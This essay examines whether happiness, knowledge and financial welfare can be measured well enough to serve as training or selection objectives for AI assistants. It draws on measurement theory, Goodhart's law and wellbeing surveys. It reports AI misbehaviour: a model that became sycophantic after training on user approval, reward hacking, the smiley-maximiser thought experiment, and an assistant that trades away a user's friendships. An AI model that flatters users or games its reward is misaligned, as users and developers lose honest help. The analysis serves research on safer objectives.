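# Happiness, learning and financial welfare as objectives for AI: which measures are reliable enough to optimise

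## What a measure must do to serve as an objective

Companies such as OpenAI often revise their AI assistants, and each time they have to decide whether the new version is better than the old one. They base much of that decision on numbers, usually measures of whether people liked an answer and whether they came back. Some researchers want developers to aim at making people happier, more knowledgeable or financially better off. That can only work if those outcomes can be measured well enough that a system built to raise the measure also improves the outcomes themselves.

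A company might have two candidate versions of an assistant and want to release the one that leaves users happier, better informed and financially better off. One user, a nurse with £20,000 in savings, asks whether to put it into a friend's café. Version A praises the plan and drafts a message accepting. Version B asks about the rent, shows her how to work out how many coffees a day the café must sell to break even, and suggests that she see the accounts first. She will probably enjoy version A more that evening. She will learn more from version B, and in three years she may be much richer for it, or she may have missed a good investment. The company doesn't see her enjoyment, her learning or her finances, only whether she pressed the thumbs-up button and whether she opened the app again the next week.

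### Construct, proxy and objective

Social scientists call the thing they want to know about a *construct*. Here the constructs are the nurse's happiness, her knowledge and her financial welfare. A *measure* is a rule that turns observations into a number, such as the balance of her savings account on the first of the month. The same balance becomes a *proxy* when the company uses it to stand for her financial welfare, and an *objective* when the company builds, selects or trains the assistant to raise it.

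*Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) traces many of the harms of automated decisions to the gap between a construct and its measure, which engineers tend to treat as the same thing. A researcher who uses income as a proxy for social and economic standing assumes that the two are equal, even if nobody writes the assumption down. An artist with a large fortune and a small income is then ranked far too low. The nurse's savings balance has the same weakness, because it would also go up if she stopped going to the dentist.

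### Reliability and validity

*Reliability* is the share of the variation in a measure that is not random error. It is close to 1 when the true values in a group vary much more than the errors, and one half when the two vary equally. The usual check is to measure the same thing twice. Jacobs and Wallach retell the case of Tim Clifford, a New York teacher with 26 years' experience, whose school rated him by a formula based on his pupils' test scores. He got 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. Teachers do not change that much in a year, so most of the difference must have come from the formula. Financial measures can also be unreliable. Britain's Universal Credit benefit system counted income over a rolling one-month window, so a claimant paid £1,000 a month who received payments on March 30 and April 29 could appear to earn £2,000 a month.

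A perfectly repeatable number can still be a number for the wrong thing. *Validity* is the degree to which a measure captures its construct and supports the use that people make of it. It comes in degrees, and researchers look for it from several sides:

- *Content validity* asks whether the measure covers the whole construct. Income leaves out wealth, education and occupation, so it covers only a part of social standing.
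- *Convergent validity* asks whether the measure agrees with other, sound measures of the same construct. Sarah Wysocki, another teacher in Jacobs and Wallach's account, had a low score from such a formula and excellent reviews from her principal, her colleagues and the parents.
- *Predictive validity* asks whether the measure predicts other things that ought to go with the construct. American health programmes that used the cost of a patient's care as a proxy for need did badly here: Black and white patients with similar predicted costs did not have similar health, because they had not had the same access to care.

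These checks contribute to an overall judgement of *construct validity*. *The Measurement Revolution?* (2026), a paper on AI and measurement in economics, draws on an account of it by the psychologists Cronbach and Meehl. Nobody can observe a construct directly, so the researcher writes down what theory says it should correlate with, what it should be distinct from and how stable it should be across settings, then tests the measure against all of these expectations. For instance, a test of what users learned from an assistant should correlate with their exam marks and should not rise merely because they feel more confident.

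Agreement between measures is weak evidence that they are valid when they share a flaw. Two risk scores for reoffending that both count arrests will agree with each other, even though neither counts crimes. Thumbs-up ratings and return visits might agree for the same reason, if flattery raises both. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) applies Jacobs and Wallach's list of checks to a newer instrument, language models that grade other models' answers as a cheap substitute for human raters.

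### Why more users do not cure a biased measure

A company with millions of users can average out random errors in a measure, but not errors that lean in one direction. Jacobs and Wallach write each reading of a person's height as the true height plus an error. If the errors come from holding a ruler at slightly different angles and centre on zero, the average of many readings approaches the true height. On dating websites, both men and women overstate their height, men more often and by more, so a larger sample makes the average more precise but still too high.

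Bias distorts a comparison between two versions when it affects one more than the other. If every user overstates their satisfaction by half a point, both averages rise by half a point and the difference between them stays right. But suppose, for illustration, that users rate their satisfaction from 0 to 10, that answers have a standard deviation of 2, and that the company surveys 10,000 users of each version. The standard error of the difference between the averages is then about 0.03 points. If version A leaves people no better off but puts them in a mood to answer 0.1 points higher, the company sees a lead of more than three standard errors and wrongly concludes that A makes people better off. Surveying 100,000 users of each version would make the same false lead eleven standard errors, because a larger sample reduces chance error but not bias.

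### What assistants optimise today

*Preference-based training*, the method that made assistants pleasant to use, trains a model on people's judgements of which of its answers is better. Its best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which Lambert's (2025) textbook of the same name describes in three steps. The developer starts with a language model that can already follow a user's questions. People then compare answers and mark the one they prefer, and the developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict their choices. In the standard (Bradley–Terry) version, the reward model scores each answer, and the gap between two scores determines the probability that a rater would pick the higher-scoring answer, which is about 73% for a gap of one point and 88% for two. In the last step, the assistant writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts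 the assistant to make high-scoring answers more likely. This step repeats many times without human involvement.

Lambert calls the reward signal "at best a proxy objective". The reward model stands in for the raters' choices, and those choices stand in for the benefit the answer was supposed to provide. Raters choose as they read, and nobody asks them again a month later. This hardly matters for a request to summarise a document, because the reader can judge the summary on the spot, but it matters a great deal for the nurse's café.

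Developers rarely rely on preference alone. They also reward answers that a program can check, such as solutions to mathematical problems. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists several things the company considers when setting rewards, including whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it fits the company's written rules, and whether users like it. The relative weights of these signals affect how the model behaves.

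Besides approval, there are *engagement metrics*, which measure use: clicks, time spent, length of conversation and the share of users who return. They have a longer history in recommender systems, the software that picks what people see on video sites and social media. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (Denton, Davani and colleagues, 2026) describes how platforms first optimised these systems for clicks, views and likes. Researchers and platforms then saw that these signals often conflict with users' longer-term interests. The platforms turned to "long-term value", but mostly computed it from retention and continued engagement, which can rise with addiction as well as with satisfaction.

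In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), OpenAI says it does not measure success by time spent or clicks. It says it cares more about whether users did what they came for, and that less time in the product often means it worked. It also tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, which it takes as a sign that the product was useful enough to come back to. That inference is reasonable for a map or a dictionary but weaker for an assistant. A person may also return to an assistant because the last answer did not solve the problem, or because they no longer feel able to write a letter without it, and a count of returns does not distinguish between these reasons.

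Companies rely on measures such as time on a site in large part because they are cheap to collect. *We Need Positive Visions for AI Grounded in Wellbeing*, an essay by Joel Lehman and Amanda Ngo in The Gradient, points out that this is easy to measure, while a sense of meaning or the quality of a friendship is hard to measure from inside one app. Measures of wellbeing are therefore more expensive and less standardised, so companies use them less often and they have less influence on what companies build.

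### Monitoring, choosing, training

A company can use a measure to monitor a product, choose between versions of it, or train a system. OpenAI has used its thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in all three ways. It watches user feedback after a launch, compares feedback on candidate versions in small trials, and in April 2025 added the button data to the rewards in training. It withdrew the resulting model within days because the model had become sycophantic, giving agreement and praise that the evidence did not warrant. The small trials had looked good, but good results were to be expected. Because the model had been trained on user approval, approval in the trials was no longer an independent check.

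The uses of a measure differ in *optimisation pressure*, or how hard and how widely a system searches for ways to raise the measure. According to Goodhart's law, a measure tends to stop tracking what it is meant to capture once it becomes a target. The harder the system searches, the more a flaw in the measure matters.

Monitoring involves almost no search for ways to raise the measure, as long as nobody's bonus depends on it. The measure only has to move when something goes wrong, and a false alarm leads to an unnecessary investigation. Thumbs-down data meet this requirement fairly well, since OpenAI reports that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

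When a company picks the highest-scoring of the versions it has built, it selects partly for error in the measure, so reliability matters more. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, work out the simplest case, in which the measure equals the true value plus independent, normally distributed noise. A version's expected true lead is then its apparent lead multiplied by the reliability. The reliability that matters here is across versions, and it can be far lower than reliability across people, because life satisfaction varies widely between users but surely depends little on which assistant they use. If the versions' true effects have a standard deviation of 0.02 points, and the sampling error in each version's average is also 0.02 (as with 10,000 users in the illustration above), the reliability is one half, and on average half of the winner's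 lead is luck. Such noise wastes effort, but Gao and colleagues note that if it were the only error, the true value would always keep rising with the measure. That is not guaranteed when the measure is biased towards some versions.

Of the ways to use a measure, training involves the most search. Gao and colleagues quantify search as the distance between the answers a model gives before and after optimisation. Drawing *n* answers and keeping the one with the best score gives a distance of ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, which grows slowly, from 0.2 for two answers to 1.4 for ten and 5.9 for a thousand. In reinforcement learning, each step starts from where the last one ended, and without a penalty for moving away from the original model, the distance grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. Gao and colleagues warn against ranking methods by this distance, because a model can change a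 lot in ways that don't affect the reward. Even so, training keeps producing new candidates, while choosing is limited to those already built.

Choosing between versions of a product with a measure therefore requires stronger evidence than monitoring with it, and training on it requires stronger evidence still. To monitor with a measure, a company needs evidence that it responds to problems in the current product. To choose between versions, the company needs evidence that differences in their scores reflect differences in the outcome the measure stands for, and that no version changes the measure's bias. To train on the measure, the company needs evidence that it will stay accurate for behaviour that does not exist yet and that training will find because it scores well. These uses can overlap. A company that repeatedly picks the version with the best return rate and builds the next candidates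 from it is slowly training on the return rate.

Researchers disagree about whether measures of wellbeing should ever be used for training. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being*, propose asking users follow-up questions days or weeks after a conversation and using the answers first for evaluation and then, "where validated", for training. Lehman and Ngo want a variety of measures, none of them a direct target, although they also propose training on feedback from therapists, which comes close. Some developers already optimise for such measures. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) reports a system optimised for a composite of longer-term outcomes, which combines signals about the therapeutic process and the relationship so that retention alone does not earn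 reward. Its ethics statement acknowledges that the same method could be used to optimise for engagement alone.

### Happiness, knowledge and wealth as replacements

AI Safety Book's *Wellbeing*, part of an online textbook, summarises three main philosophical accounts of what makes a life go well: getting what one prefers, having more pleasure than pain, and possessing certain objective goods, such as health, relationships and knowledge. Each account lends some support to one of the candidate objectives. Happiness is close to pleasure, money is the most general means of getting what one prefers, and knowledge is on most lists of objective goods. A company can therefore start without deciding which account is right. The candidates are also practical to measure, since surveys, examinations and bank statements were in use long before AI assistants.

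Wealth is the least plausible of the three as an end in itself. Lehman and Ngo observe that a society cares about its national income only so far as income improves lives, and the same is true of a household's savings.

The three goals can also conflict. An assistant that does a student's exercise removes the effort through which the student would have learned. Denton and colleagues cite a year-long study of cancer specialists in which early gains in productivity came with a gradual loss of expertise, so the same tool would have scored well on output and badly on skill. Happiness now can also conflict with happiness later. Anderson and colleagues describe a user who keeps asking for reassurance about an ambiguous romance. No single soothing answer is wrong, but weeks of them can delay an honest look at the relationship. A company that combines the three goals into one score has to decide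 how much learning justifies a given loss of happiness, and no measurement can settle that. Optimising the score can also sacrifice anything it leaves out. Lehman and Ngo give the example of autonomy. A system that optimises a happiness measure that omits autonomy might make people content by making their decisions for them.

Four questions apply to any measure that might replace approval or engagement: what it captures, how accurately it does so, how it can rise without the good it stands for, and how soon it is available. The share of users who return within thirty days, for example, captures a mixture of usefulness, habit and dependence. It has almost no random error, since the company's logs record every visit. It can rise when the assistant leaves problems unsolved or users less capable. It is available in a month, which is soon enough to choose between versions A and B, and years before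 the nurse knows how the café turned out.

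## How measures fail when they become targets

Suppose a company notices that people who return to its assistant have mostly found it useful, and starts choosing versions by their return rate. It will then also favour versions that bring people back for worse reasons. Choosing versions this way weakens the link between returning and usefulness, even though the link was real when the company found it.

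### Goodhart, Campbell and Strathern

The British economist Charles Goodhart met this problem in monetary policy. In 1971 the UK authorities changed the way they managed money and credit. Goodhart (1984), in *Problems of Monetary Management*, a reprint of a 1975 paper, calls the experience that followed "troublesome and at times unhappy". That paper is the source of Goodhart's law, which states that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". Steele (1999) explains in *What is Goodhart's Law?* that the regularities are genuine but depend heavily on the institutions of the period that the data come from. For instance, economists can estimate from past data how much money people hold at each interest rate. If a central bank then bases policy on the estimate, banks and their customers face new conditions and may behave in new ways, so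 the estimate can fail even if nobody cheats.

The American psychologist Donald Campbell was more concerned with people who do cheat. Campbell (1979), in *Assessing the impact of planned social change*, proposed two "pessimistic laws" about the numbers that governments use to judge social programmes. The more a number is used to make decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more it will "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". Some American police forces were judged on the share of crimes they solved. A burglar caught in the act could get a lighter sentence by confessing to more unsolved burglaries, probably including some that he had not committed, which made both the statistics and the sentences wrong. Campbell also describes employment offices where staff gave quick, useless interviews because their managers counted the cases they handled.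 When managers counted job placements instead, staff concentrated on the people who were easiest to place. Both practices raised the count but gave less help to the people who most needed work.

Campbell notes that people trusted Chicago's census more than its election results, even though the census had hardly any safeguards and the vote had elaborate ones. He thought they were right, because votes decided who got jobs, money and power, while politicians had long made little use of the census. This matters for wellbeing surveys because most of what researchers know about them comes from surveys in which nothing depended on the answers. Campbell expected that once people knew an opinion survey would decide the fate of a local programme, there would be campaigns telling residents how to reply, exaggerated complaints, and something like ballot-box stuffing.

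The most familiar wording comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's *'Improving ratings'* (1997), which discusses audits of British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Strathern took the idea from Keith Hoskin, who had written about accountability a year earlier. Her example is the upper-second-class degree. The more everyone expects to get one, the less it helps to tell students apart. This failure differs from both a collapsing regularity and a corrupted statistic, since the students may all have earned their degrees.

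Strathern's sentence is too strong if taken literally, because it drops Goodhart's "tend to" and Campbell's "the more". A person who sets a savings target can still tell from her balance how much money she has. How badly a measure fails depends on how it differs from the goal and how hard someone optimises it.

### Four ways for a measure and a goal to come apart

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four variants, which they call regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

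The *regressional* variant arises whenever someone selects on an imperfect measure. Suppose a company compares ten savings apps and picks the one whose users' balances grew most last year. The app is probably good, but its users also had a lucky year, with more bonuses and fewer emergency repairs than usual, so their balances will probably grow less next year. Luck inflates the lead of a winning version in a trial in the same way.

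In the *extremal* variant, a relationship that holds over the ordinary range breaks down outside it. Within the ordinary range of moods, people who report feeling cheerful tend to have lives that are going well. But someone who reports perfect elation every day for a month while sleeping two hours a night may be having a manic episode. A system that keeps raising reported mood will eventually reach levels at which nobody has checked whether the reports still indicate that a person's life is going well.

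In the *causal* variant, the measure correlates with the goal but does not cause it. Students who ask their tutor many questions tend to learn more, partly because curious students do more of both. If a developer made an assistant end every answer by inviting another question, students would ask more questions but might not learn more.

The *adversarial* variant requires someone with a goal of their own. If a bank lends to people with large balances, an applicant has a reason to borrow £5,000 from a cousin the week before applying. The bank can then no longer use balances to tell careful savers from people who borrowed the money. In Campbell's clearest example of this variant, contractors in Texarkana who were paid according to pupils' gains on a test taught the pupils the answers.

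Each variant calls for a different check. More data will reduce the regressional error if that error is sampling noise, but it does little about the other three variants. To find out whether more questions lead to more learning, the developer has to vary the number of questions in an experiment and then test what students know. To find out what very high mood scores mean, researchers have to study people who have them. A bank that suspects applicants of manipulating their balances can look at the balances over a year instead of on one day, but this works only until applicants learn about the new check.

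### How much of a measured gain is real

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, study the problem with one equation:

M = G + ξ

*M* is the measure, *G* is the goal, and ξ (xi) is the discrepancy between them. Each option, such as a version of an assistant or a single answer, has its own value of all three. Optimisation here means keeping only the options whose measure exceeds a threshold *m*, and then raising the threshold. The model doesn't depend on how the options are found, so it applies to a manager choosing between products as well as to a training run. What matters is how good the remaining options are on average and whether the measure still correlates with the goal among them.

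In the simplest case, the goal and the discrepancy both follow bell curves centred on zero (they are jointly Gaussian). Write *a* for the variance of the goal, *b* for the variance of the discrepancy and *c* for the covariance between them. For a high threshold, the average goal among the remaining options is roughly

E[G | M > m] ≈ (a + c) / (a + b + 2c) × m

With *a* = 1, *b* = 0.5 and *c* = 0, the fraction is 1/1.5, so two thirds of a measured gain is real. An option that scores 3 points above the mean is, on average, 2 points better than the mean. When *c* is zero, the fraction is the reliability of the measure across options.

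The covariance can raise or lower the fraction. If *c* is 0.4, better options tend to be overrated, and the fraction drops to 1.4/2.3, or 0.61. If *c* is −0.4, better options tend to be underrated, and the fraction rises to 0.6/0.7, or 0.86. Underrating good options makes a high score more informative because an option that scores well despite being underrated has to be very good.

This result depends on Majka and El-Mhamdi's assumption that the goal varies more than the discrepancy. Without that assumption, the same fraction can be negative. With *a* = 1, *b* = 4 and *c* = −1.5, it is −0.5/2, so the goal falls by a quarter of a point for each point the measure rises. The assumption could easily fail for versions of an assistant. Their true effects on life satisfaction may differ by a few hundredths of a point, while their effects on people's mood when answering a survey may differ by more.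 The covariance is also negative if the versions that tell people unwelcome truths do more good but leave them in a worse mood.

Even in the favourable case, the measure gets worse at ranking options as their scores rise. With *a* = 1, *b* = 0.5 and *c* = 0, the correlation between measure and goal is about 0.8 across all options. Among the roughly seven in a thousand that score above 3, it is only about 0.4, and it approaches zero as the threshold rises. The company has found very good options but can hardly tell which of them is best. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this outcome *benign* because the goal keeps rising.

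### When the errors have heavy tails

A value drawn from a bell curve is more than five standard deviations above the average only about once in 3.5 million draws. Some quantities, such as personal wealth, have *heavy tails*, which means that extreme values are far more common. The errors of a reward model might also have heavy tails. Most answers might get roughly the right score, while a few contain some odd feature that makes the score far too high.

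If the gap between a measure and the goal has a heavy tail and the goal does not, a very high score is much more likely to come from a huge error than from a very good option. If the gap is also independent of the goal, optimising the measure harder eventually selects options that are little better than ones picked at random.

Developers often penalise a model in training for moving too far from the original one, but this does not reliably stop it from exploiting errors in the measure. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso showed in 2024 (as recounted by Majka and El-Mhamdi) that when rewards are heavy-tailed, there is always a model with an arbitrarily high score, a small penalty and a low true value. Such a model can behave normally nearly all the time and very occasionally produce an answer that is mistakenly given an enormous score.

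The goal can also fall as the measure rises. Majka and El-Mhamdi construct a case in which the goal is never negative and averages 1, and the options with the lowest goal tend to have the largest discrepancies. This can happen with investment funds if the worst ones make the most extravagant claims. In their construction, the average goal among options scoring above *m* shrinks in proportion to 1/*m*^(*b*−1), where *b* now describes how quickly large discrepancies become rare. If *b* is 3 and the smallest possible discrepancy is 1, about one option in 400 scores above 20, and the average goal among those options is only about 0.0025, compared with 1 for options chosen at random.

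Strangely, a larger *b*, which means a lighter tail, makes the goal fall faster as the threshold rises. The link between bad options and large errors causes the collapse, and a heavy tail alone does not create that link. Majka and El-Mhamdi prove the collapse only for this construction.

They distinguish four outcomes in all:

| Outcome | Correlation between measure and goal at high scores | Average goal as the measure rises | A case that produces it |
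|---|---|---|---|
| No Goodhart effect | Stays positive | Approaches its maximum | Heavy-tailed goal, light-tailed discrepancy |
| Benign | Falls to zero | Approaches its maximum | Both Gaussian, with the goal varying more |
| Weak | Not part of the definition | Stays below some level short of its maximum | Light-tailed goal, independent heavy-tailed discrepancy |
| Strong | Not part of the definition | Approaches its minimum | Heavy-tailed discrepancy that is largest for the worst options |

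We can't tell which row describes a given measure without examining its errors, which are hard to observe because the goal itself is. Majka and El-Mhamdi call for empirical studies of how common heavy tails are in practice.

### A survey with a top score of ten

Scores on a life satisfaction survey from 0 to 10 have no heavy tails, because no answer can be wrong by more than ten points. But the scale also has a ceiling, so it cannot record improvement for people who already answer 10.

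Suppose satisfaction has no upper limit, but people answer 10 whenever theirs is 10 or higher. Version A of an assistant brings its typical user to 10, version B to 12 and version C to 15. All three score 10, so the survey cannot show that C is better than A. The upper-second-class degrees Strathern described had the same problem. A milder form of the problem starts well before every user answers 10. If the current version averages 9.9, no later version can beat it by more than 0.1 points, however much good it does. A version can also raise its average by persuading some of the users who answer 9 to round up to 10.

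A bounded scale does not rule out the strong outcome either. Suppose version D leaves people at a true 8 and they answer 8, while version E leaves them at a true 3 but they answer 10 because it has led them to think that is the polite answer. A company that picks the highest score will pick E. The seven-point error is not statistically extreme, since it fits well within the scale. The company can make the same mistake without influencing anyone's answers if unhappy users leave before the survey reaches them. The average then rises although nobody's life has improved, much as the employment office's numbers rose when it concentrated on easy cases.

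How soon the ceiling matters depends on the survey question. An assistant is unlikely to bring its users near the top of a life satisfaction scale, so small biases are a more pressing problem for that measure. Ratings collected straight after a conversation may reach the top much sooner, because a user who gets a correct answer to a simple request has little reason to give less than full marks.

### What the objective leaves out

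A measure can fail even when it is accurate, if it covers only part of the goal. Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell analysed this case in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020), using a model inspired, as Majka and El-Mhamdi note, by the economics of incomplete contracts.

In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, a person cares about several features of the world and always prefers more of each. The features compete for limited resources, so beyond some point more of one means less of another. The person gives a machine an objective that covers only some of the features. If the machine keeps optimising that objective indefinitely, it will reduce the omitted features as far as it can, because the resources they use could go towards the features in the objective. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also work out the conditions under which the person's overall welfare falls without limit.

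Suppose a user has ten free hours a week. She spends two learning Spanish and two with friends, and wastes the other six. Suppose also that her welfare is the square root of her hours of Spanish plus the square root of her hours with friends, so it starts at 2.83. The developer rewards her AI assistant only for her progress in Spanish.

At first the assistant fills her wasted hours with Spanish. Her welfare peaks at 4.24, with eight hours of Spanish and two with friends. By then she has no idle hours left, so more Spanish has to replace time with friends. Her welfare falls to 4.00 at nine hours and one, and to 3.16 at ten and none, which is still better than where she began. Her Spanish improves the whole time, so measuring only her Spanish can't show when her welfare starts to fall.

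A different assumption about friendship makes the outcome much worse. If her welfare is the sum of the logarithms of the two numbers, it rises from 1.39 to 2.77 as the assistant fills the idle hours. It then falls to about zero when she has six minutes a week left for her friends, and keeps falling without limit as those minutes disappear. Leaving something out of the objective is therefore most dangerous when people can't do without it and it competes with what the objective rewards.

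These assumptions are strong. Goods do not always compete, since learning Spanish might bring her new friends. No company optimises indefinitely, and the user can close the app. But the early part of the example does not depend on these assumptions. While she has idle hours to fill, even an objective that ignores friendship makes her better off, so a company that tests its assistant only at that stage will get good results.

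### Machines built to make people happy

In 2002 the American computer scientist Bill Hibbard proposed in a book that superintelligent machines should maximise human happiness. Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, recounts the argument that followed.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, asked in 2011 how a machine meant to make people happy would measure its success. Happy people tend to smile, so it might count smiling faces. The easiest way to get a very large number of them would be to manufacture them, and a powerful enough machine could fill the universe with tiny molecular smileys. In Manheim and Garrabrant's terms, this is partly a causal failure, because making a smile does not make anyone happy. It is also an extremal failure, because in ordinary life smiling faces belong to people.

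Hibbard and others answered that a machine that confuses happiness with smileys is hardly intelligent, let alone superintelligent. They have a point about understanding, since current language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing and can all explain why a smiley is not a happy person. Heylighen goes further, arguing that these models absorb human values along with human knowledge and have no drives of their own that would lead them to pursue a goal at humanity's expense.

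The answer is less convincing as a defence of the measure. A student may know that a multiple-choice exam is a poor test of understanding and still cram for it, because it decides who gets a place. Likewise, training on a measure favours whatever behaviour scores well, whether or not the model could explain what is wrong with it. Heylighen accepts that this problem is real, though he rejects the predicted disaster. *Reward hacking*, in which a system finds a way to raise its reward without doing what the designer intended, has occurred in far simpler machines than Hibbard's.

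Better measures than smiles can also fail as targets. A machine that maximised people's answers to a life satisfaction survey could lower their expectations, or survey them only after good news. If it maximised pleasure, measured directly and without error, it could give everybody a drug. People who think pleasure is all that makes a life go well might accept the drug, but those who also care about knowledge or friendship would not. They disagree about what happiness is, and more accurate measurement cannot resolve that.

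Heylighen doubts that anyone could write down a complete measure of human values, because real decisions involve too many interacting considerations. He prefers the cyberneticist Ross Ashby's idea that reaching a goal means keeping many variables within acceptable limits rather than maximising one.

### Why many proxies work anyway

People use proxies every day without serious harm. The driving test is an imperfect measure of safe driving, and learners practise specifically for it, yet those who pass are usually safer than those who fail. The user with ten free hours was better off for the first six hours that her assistant filled. One objection to Goodhart's law as a slogan is that it leaves out how far a measure can be optimised before it fails, and many purposes need only a little optimisation.

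In controlled experiments, Gao and colleagues (2022) showed how optimising a measure can help at first and then do harm. They used a large reward model to define the true score and trained other reward models on its outputs to serve as proxies. As they optimised against a proxy, its score kept rising, while the true score typically rose, levelled off and then fell. When they picked the best of *n* answers, the true score followed the formula *d*(α − β*d*), where *d* is the square root of the distance between the model's answers before and after optimisation. Here α measures how much optimisation helps at first, and β how quickly that benefit declines. The true score peaks at *d* = α/(2β). Gao and colleagues could find this peak because their own model defined the true score, but a company optimising for its users' wellbeing has no such model.

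A made-up example shows why it is so hard to guess where the peak is. Suppose that one in every 1,000 answers an assistant might give is worthless but gets the top score, while all other answers get the score they deserve. If the company generates ten answers and keeps the one with the highest score, the measure works very well, because there is only a 1% chance that a worthless top-scorer is among them. With 1,000 answers the chance rises to 63%, and with 10,000 it is almost certain, even though the measure hasn't changed. A tester who reads 100 answers before launch has about a 90% chance of seeing none of these worthless top-scorers.

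In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue that developers of general-purpose AI will always have some gap between what they want and what they get. Part of the gap comes from writing down the wrong objective, and the rest comes from training, because a model has limited capacity, learns from limited data and never finds the perfect solution. For instance, a model trained to recognise insects in photographs may fail when there are no leaves behind the insect, because it partly learned to recognise the leaves. A reward model could likewise come to treat a warm tone as a sign of good advice, because the two went together in the answers people rated.

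Maier and colleagues also point out that a system can change the people it serves, as when a recommender's suggestions alter what users want to see. A relationship the company measured may then no longer hold for the same users a year later. They set this complication aside in their main argument, but it matters for measures of happiness, because an assistant that people talk to every day could change what they expect from life and so how they answer questions about their happiness.

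They conclude that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance, that the strong outcome is plausibly the default under heavy optimisation, and that developers should therefore accept a limit on how far they optimise. The first claim is persuasive where the developer cannot observe the goal. The second is weaker, because Majka and El-Mhamdi get the strong outcome from a discrepancy designed to be largest where the goal is lowest, and their results with bell curves are benign. Real measures may well resemble the bad case more than the benign one, but the theorems do not establish this.

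The case for modest pressure therefore depends on several conditions, which somebody has to check. The measure must track the goal across the available options, not only across people. The options should differ more in how well they serve the goal than in measurement error, and the worst options should not be the most overrated. Changing the measured quantity must cause the goal to change, and the options must resemble those on which somebody has tested that link. The scale should have room at the top to record further improvement. The people who produce the number should have little to gain from faking it, and the improvement should not come from sacrificing things the measure leaves out.

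A company may easily meet most of these conditions when it uses the measure to compare two versions built by the same team a month apart, but they are much harder to meet when it trains on the measure, as OpenAI did with its thumbs-up data.

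## What wellbeing surveys measure

Suppose the nurse put her savings into the café and, three years later, it is doing well. She earns more than she did at the hospital and is proud of what she and her friend have built, but she works six days a week, sleeps badly and worries about the rent. She may tell an interviewer that she rates her satisfaction with life at 8 out of 10 and her happiness yesterday at 4. Both answers can be accurate, so a company that wants to make its users happier has to decide which rating to raise.

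### Three theories and their questions

The three main accounts of wellbeing lead to different questions about a person. Hedonists, who count only pleasure and pain, would ask how she felt hour by hour. People who hold the preference view would ask whether she is getting what she wants, and those who believe in a list of objective goods would ask about her friendships, health and knowledge.

Most economists work with the preference view, but they don't think every choice reveals a preference that counts towards wellbeing. *From Happiness Data to Economic Conclusions* (Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues, 2023) describes the choices that would count as the ones people would make under ideal conditions, such as full information, time to think and no temptation. Nobody observes such choices, which is one reason economists became interested in surveys. The paper suggests that a question about life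 satisfaction may suit the preference view, and a question about happiness the hedonist view.

The OECD (2025), an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, makes a similar division in its updated *Guidelines on Measuring Subjective Well-being*. It separates *life evaluation*, a person's considered judgement of their life, from *affect*, their feelings at a particular time. Its third component is *eudaimonia*, a sense of living well that includes purpose, autonomy and personal growth. The main instruments fit the three theories roughly as follows:

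| Instrument | An item from it | Possible answers | Closest theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life satisfaction question | "Overall, how satisfied are you with life as a whole these days?" | 0 to 10 | Preferences |
| Cantril ladder | "On which step of the ladder would you say you personally feel you stand" | 0 to 10 | Preferences |
| Satisfaction with Life Scale | "In most ways my life is close to my ideal." | 1 to 7, for each of five statements | Preferences |
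| Momentary sampling | "How do you feel right now?" | A slider from very bad to very good | Pleasure |
| Day reconstruction or time diary | "Was this moment pleasant or unpleasant?" | −3 to +3, for each activity | Pleasure |
| Questions on meaning and flourishing | "Most days I get a sense of accomplishment from what I do." | 0 to 10 | Objective goods |

The polling company Gallup asks people to imagine a ladder whose top step is the best possible life for them and whose bottom step is the worst, then asks which step they are on. Two people with the same job and the same friends can choose different steps because they imagine different best lives. The Satisfaction with Life Scale, which the psychologist Ed Diener and his colleagues published in 1985, asks people how much they agree with five statements. Using five makes the total less sensitive to how someone reads any single statement.

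In momentary sampling, a phone prompts people at random times to report how they feel, so they don't rely on memory. This is expensive and can annoy participants. In 2004 the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and colleagues proposed a cheaper approximation, the *day reconstruction method*, in which people divide a day into episodes, note what they were doing and with whom, and rate their feelings in each. Researchers can weight the ratings by the length of each episode. If the nurse spends eleven hours in the café at 0, an hour on the accounts at −3 and four hours with her family at +2, her day averages (0 − 3 + 8)/16, or about 0.3. Her pride in the café hardly affects this average, because she seldom stops to think about it.

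None of the instruments measures exactly what its theory counts as wellbeing. If the nurse's friend is hiding large losses from her, she may answer 8 even though she doesn't have the sound business and honest partner she wants. Similarly, someone answering the questions on flourishing can agree that her life has been a process of learning without having learned much, so a believer in objective goods would also test her knowledge and check her health. The OECD treats people's own assessments as only one part of wellbeing, alongside income, health, skills, safety and social connections.

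The mismatch is partly historical. Benjamin and colleagues note that researchers studying marriage, personality, mental health and old age designed most of these questions between the 1920s and the 1970s, with no economic use in mind. Economists still disagree about what period an answer covers. They often estimate the cost of unemployment by comparing the satisfaction people lose without a job with the satisfaction they gain from extra income. Suppose the result is £20,000. That is a one-off cost if people were rating only their current circumstances, but if they were rating their whole lifetime, it is closer to £20,000 a year and the total is many times higher. A company that found a 0.1-point gain in its users' satisfaction would face the same ambiguity.

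### Can people be wrong about how well they live?

In 1974 the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give people any experience they liked, such as writing a great novel, while they floated in a tank and believed it was real. Many people say they would refuse to use it. If they are right, something other than experience matters, and even a perfect record of a person's feelings would leave it out.

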